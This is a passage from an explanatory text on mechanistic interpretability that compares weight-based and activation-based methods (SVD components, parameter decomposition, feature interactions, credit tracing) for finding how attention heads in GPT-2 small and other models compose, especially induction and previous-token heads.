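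The same method pointed to a connection between heads 8.3 and 9.9 that nobody had described. Of all the heads before layer 9, 8.3 had the component with the highest score for 9.9's queries. When the researchers ran the model, they found that 8.3 attends to nouns that fit the current verb. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to a suitable noun and about 5% to an unsuitable one.

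Evidence that 8.3 affects 9.9 was weaker. Adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the expected token from 9% to 12% on average, with inconsistent results across examples. The researchers used the weights to find a head with a recognisable role, but a component's high score poorly predicted the size of its effect.

### Why did no component stand out between 4.11 and 5.5?

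Two-layer courses teach K-composition from a previous-token head to an induction head, and this is the one case where splitting didn't help. Merullo and colleagues report in an appendix that no component stood out for heads 4.11 and 5.5, but they don't explain why. They tried only this pair, so the result doesn't show that the method fails on K-composition in general.

A likely reason is that induction needs many directions. An S-inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, and one number can do that. An induction head has to recognise any token in the vocabulary, so the previous-token head must pass on much more information.

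In the original A B C A circuit, the previous-token head's three components all score 0.577, so none stands out even though the circuit works perfectly. If two heads the size of those in GPT-2 small shared all 64 directions equally, every component would score 0.125. This is more than three times the chance level, but no component would stand out from the others in its head. The projection kernel is better suited to this case because it adds up all the shared directions, and it ranks some pairs of previous-token and induction heads highly.

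At least two other explanations are possible. The useful directions may be mixed with unread ones, as in the component for A, or part of the message may reach head 5.5 through MLP 4. A student could test the first explanation by removing the components of 4.11 in larger and larger groups and measuring how 5.5 attends on repeated random tokens. A gradual decline would suggest that the message is spread across many components.

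### Components that span several heads

Dividing a head by its singular values requires directions at right angles, allows at most 64 components, and confines each component to a single head. Parameter decomposition drops these restrictions. It trains a set of small components to replace a weight matrix. Each component still has one input direction and one output direction.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their training favours components that together reproduce the original matrices, with only a few needed at any token. Removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output unchanged. To enforce this, training searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

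The method found about 10,000 useful components, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position. They are an imperfect replacement, since keeping only the components marked as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Head 1.1 is this model's main previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads also attend to recent tokens. One query component and one key component, both needed at nearly every token, produce high attention scores at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted this pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had shown it.

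The same query component also works with a second key component, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes several heads, including 1.1, attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Head 1.1 therefore has several roles, which it shares with other heads. The heads that attend to recent tokens also seem to read largely different parts of the residual stream, so a student who multiplies only head 1.1's matrices would miss some of the information about recent tokens that later layers receive.

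This method analyzes the model's weights, but its results also depend on text. Once the components exist, one can compute how strongly a query component and a key component interact by multiplying weights. The only fact Bushnaq and colleagues take from text at this step is whether each component's activation is usually positive or negative. But training runs the model on text to decide which components to use, so different training text could lead to different components.

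### Removing the induction pattern from head 5.5

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied another form of parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small. They trained 6,144 components for each of the model's 72 attention and MLP matrices, using two billion tokens of web text. Each component is tied to a feature of the residual stream and contributes only at tokens where that feature is active.

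They then studied a single sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", head 5.5 attends to "went". The largest contribution to this attention score came from a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to tokens following a name. Cao and colleagues deleted both from the weights and recalculated the head's attention. They report that this removed the induction pattern entirely, but elsewhere they write only that it suppressed the pattern.

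The deletion shows that head 5.5 needs these components to attend to "went" in this sentence. It doesn't explain how the head picks "went" over "and", which also follows a name. To do that, the head must match "John" in particular, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no component for "the token after John". The components also can't explain induction on random tokens, since few of those are names.

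The study also shows that head 4.11, the model's best-known previous-token head, doesn't depend on position alone. Some of the components behind its attention to the previous token are active at almost every position in the sentence. Others are more specific, such as a query component that responds to tokens following a name and interacts with a key component that responds to names. Deleting components of this more specific kind caused the largest change in attention from "went" to "John".

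The paper also traces a connection from head 4.11 to head 5.5. At "went", the output of head 4.11 indicates that the previous token was a name. A component of head 5.5 for tokens that follow a name is among the five components that this output contributes to most strongly. But that component is in the value matrix, so the connection is V-composition. The key component is active at the same tokens, but it has its own input direction, and the paper doesn't show how strongly the output of 4.11 affects it. A student could check by taking the dot product of that input direction and the output direction of 4.11. Cao and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their calculations between layers.

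These components are less closely tied to the original weights than those of Bushnaq and colleagues, because Cao and colleagues train them to reproduce a matrix's outputs on real text without requiring them to add up to the matrix. Deleting a component changes the weights but may not remove a separate piece of them. The connections between components also vary from sentence to sentence, because each component's contribution depends on how strongly it responds to the sentence.

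### Attention scores as products of features

A different approach leaves the weights whole and splits the vectors that enter them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. If feature m has activation a_m at the destination i, and feature n has activation b_n at the source j, the attention score is

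score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_m^T W_QK f_n) + terms for biases and errors

where f_m and f_n are the features' directions. ARENA's students split attention scores in a similar way, by the head that wrote each part of the stream. Splitting by feature instead shows what the parts mean, provided that the researchers can interpret the features. In the A B C A circuit, the six coordinates are the features. The score from the last A to B consists of a single product, 5, between "the current token is A" and "the previous token was A".

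Induction in real models is more complicated. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Part of the attention score comes from "Mary" in the query matching "the token after Mary" in the key, as in the standard circuit. Another part comes from features for the names of aunts and uncles in both the query and the key. A bias in the query also favours names in general. A student who looked only for matching tokens would miss part of why these heads attend to "Sue".

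The researchers tested a simpler sentence, in which the model has to repeat the name in "Aunt Sally". When they suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name in the keys at "Sally", in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they kept the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, perhaps because later heads otherwise compensate.

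Kamath and colleagues also looked at how "Aunt" reaches the position of "Sally". The heads that move it match first names in the query with titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." in the key. This resembles the name components in head 4.11, though the researchers didn't examine the effect of position.

The factor f_m^T W_QK f_n can be computed from the weights once the features are known, but the activations depend on the chosen sentence. One result in the paper requires neither the features nor a sentence. Some heads attend when two pieces of information agree, such as "banana" and "yellow", and others when they conflict, such as "banana" and "red". The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the first group and negative for the second. This is similar to the eigenvalue test that courses use for matching and copying.

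The method explains attention scores, not the attention weights that softmax produces from them. To understand why a head attends to one position, a person still has to compare that position's score with the scores at all the others.

### Scoring Q, K and V paths from one run

The newest method of this kind, from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), runs the model once, fixes its attention weights and neuron activations, and traces a prediction backwards. It doesn't need trained features or a second sentence. At each head, the method divides credit for the output among the source positions, then among the earlier components that supplied the queries, keys and values. For keys, an earlier component's share depends on how much it contributed to the attention score. The process repeats until it reaches the token embeddings. It can also start at a particular head to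 find what feeds that head.

Chen and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small on 100 sentences from Wang and colleagues' task. For each group of later heads, they ranked the earlier heads by how much credit each received through one input.

| Later heads | Input | Earlier heads | Median rank | How often found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name movers | queries | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| name movers | keys | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |
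| S-inhibition | values | duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | values | induction | 2 | 96% |
| induction | keys | previous-token | 3 | 98% |

The first two rows show that the method can distinguish Q- from K-composition between the same heads. The last row shows the connection that Merullo and colleagues couldn't isolate in any single component. It ranks highly here because the calculation uses the vectors present in the sentence and includes everything that head 4.11 and the other previous-token heads wrote, however many directions it spans.

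Chen and colleagues always divide credit equally among the queries, keys and values, so the method doesn't show which kind of composition matters most for a given head. It also measures contribution rather than causal effect, and treats the LayerNorm divisor as a constant. A related score for how strongly one component affects later attention did predict the damage from ablations in five Pythia models, with average within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat that test on GPT-2 small.

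Every step now uses activations from a chosen sentence as well as the weights, so this is no longer weight-level analysis. A connection that the sentence doesn't use will receive little credit.

The rankings in the table also leave out layer 0, whose heads receive a lot of credit on any sentence. One run is enough to rank the connections but not to show which of them depend on the repeated name, so the researchers compared the original sentences with versions in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, the heads that path patching had identified appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the repeated name, while the strongest other components dropped by at most 19 points. The layer-0 components hardly changed, which suggests that they act much like a fixed bias.
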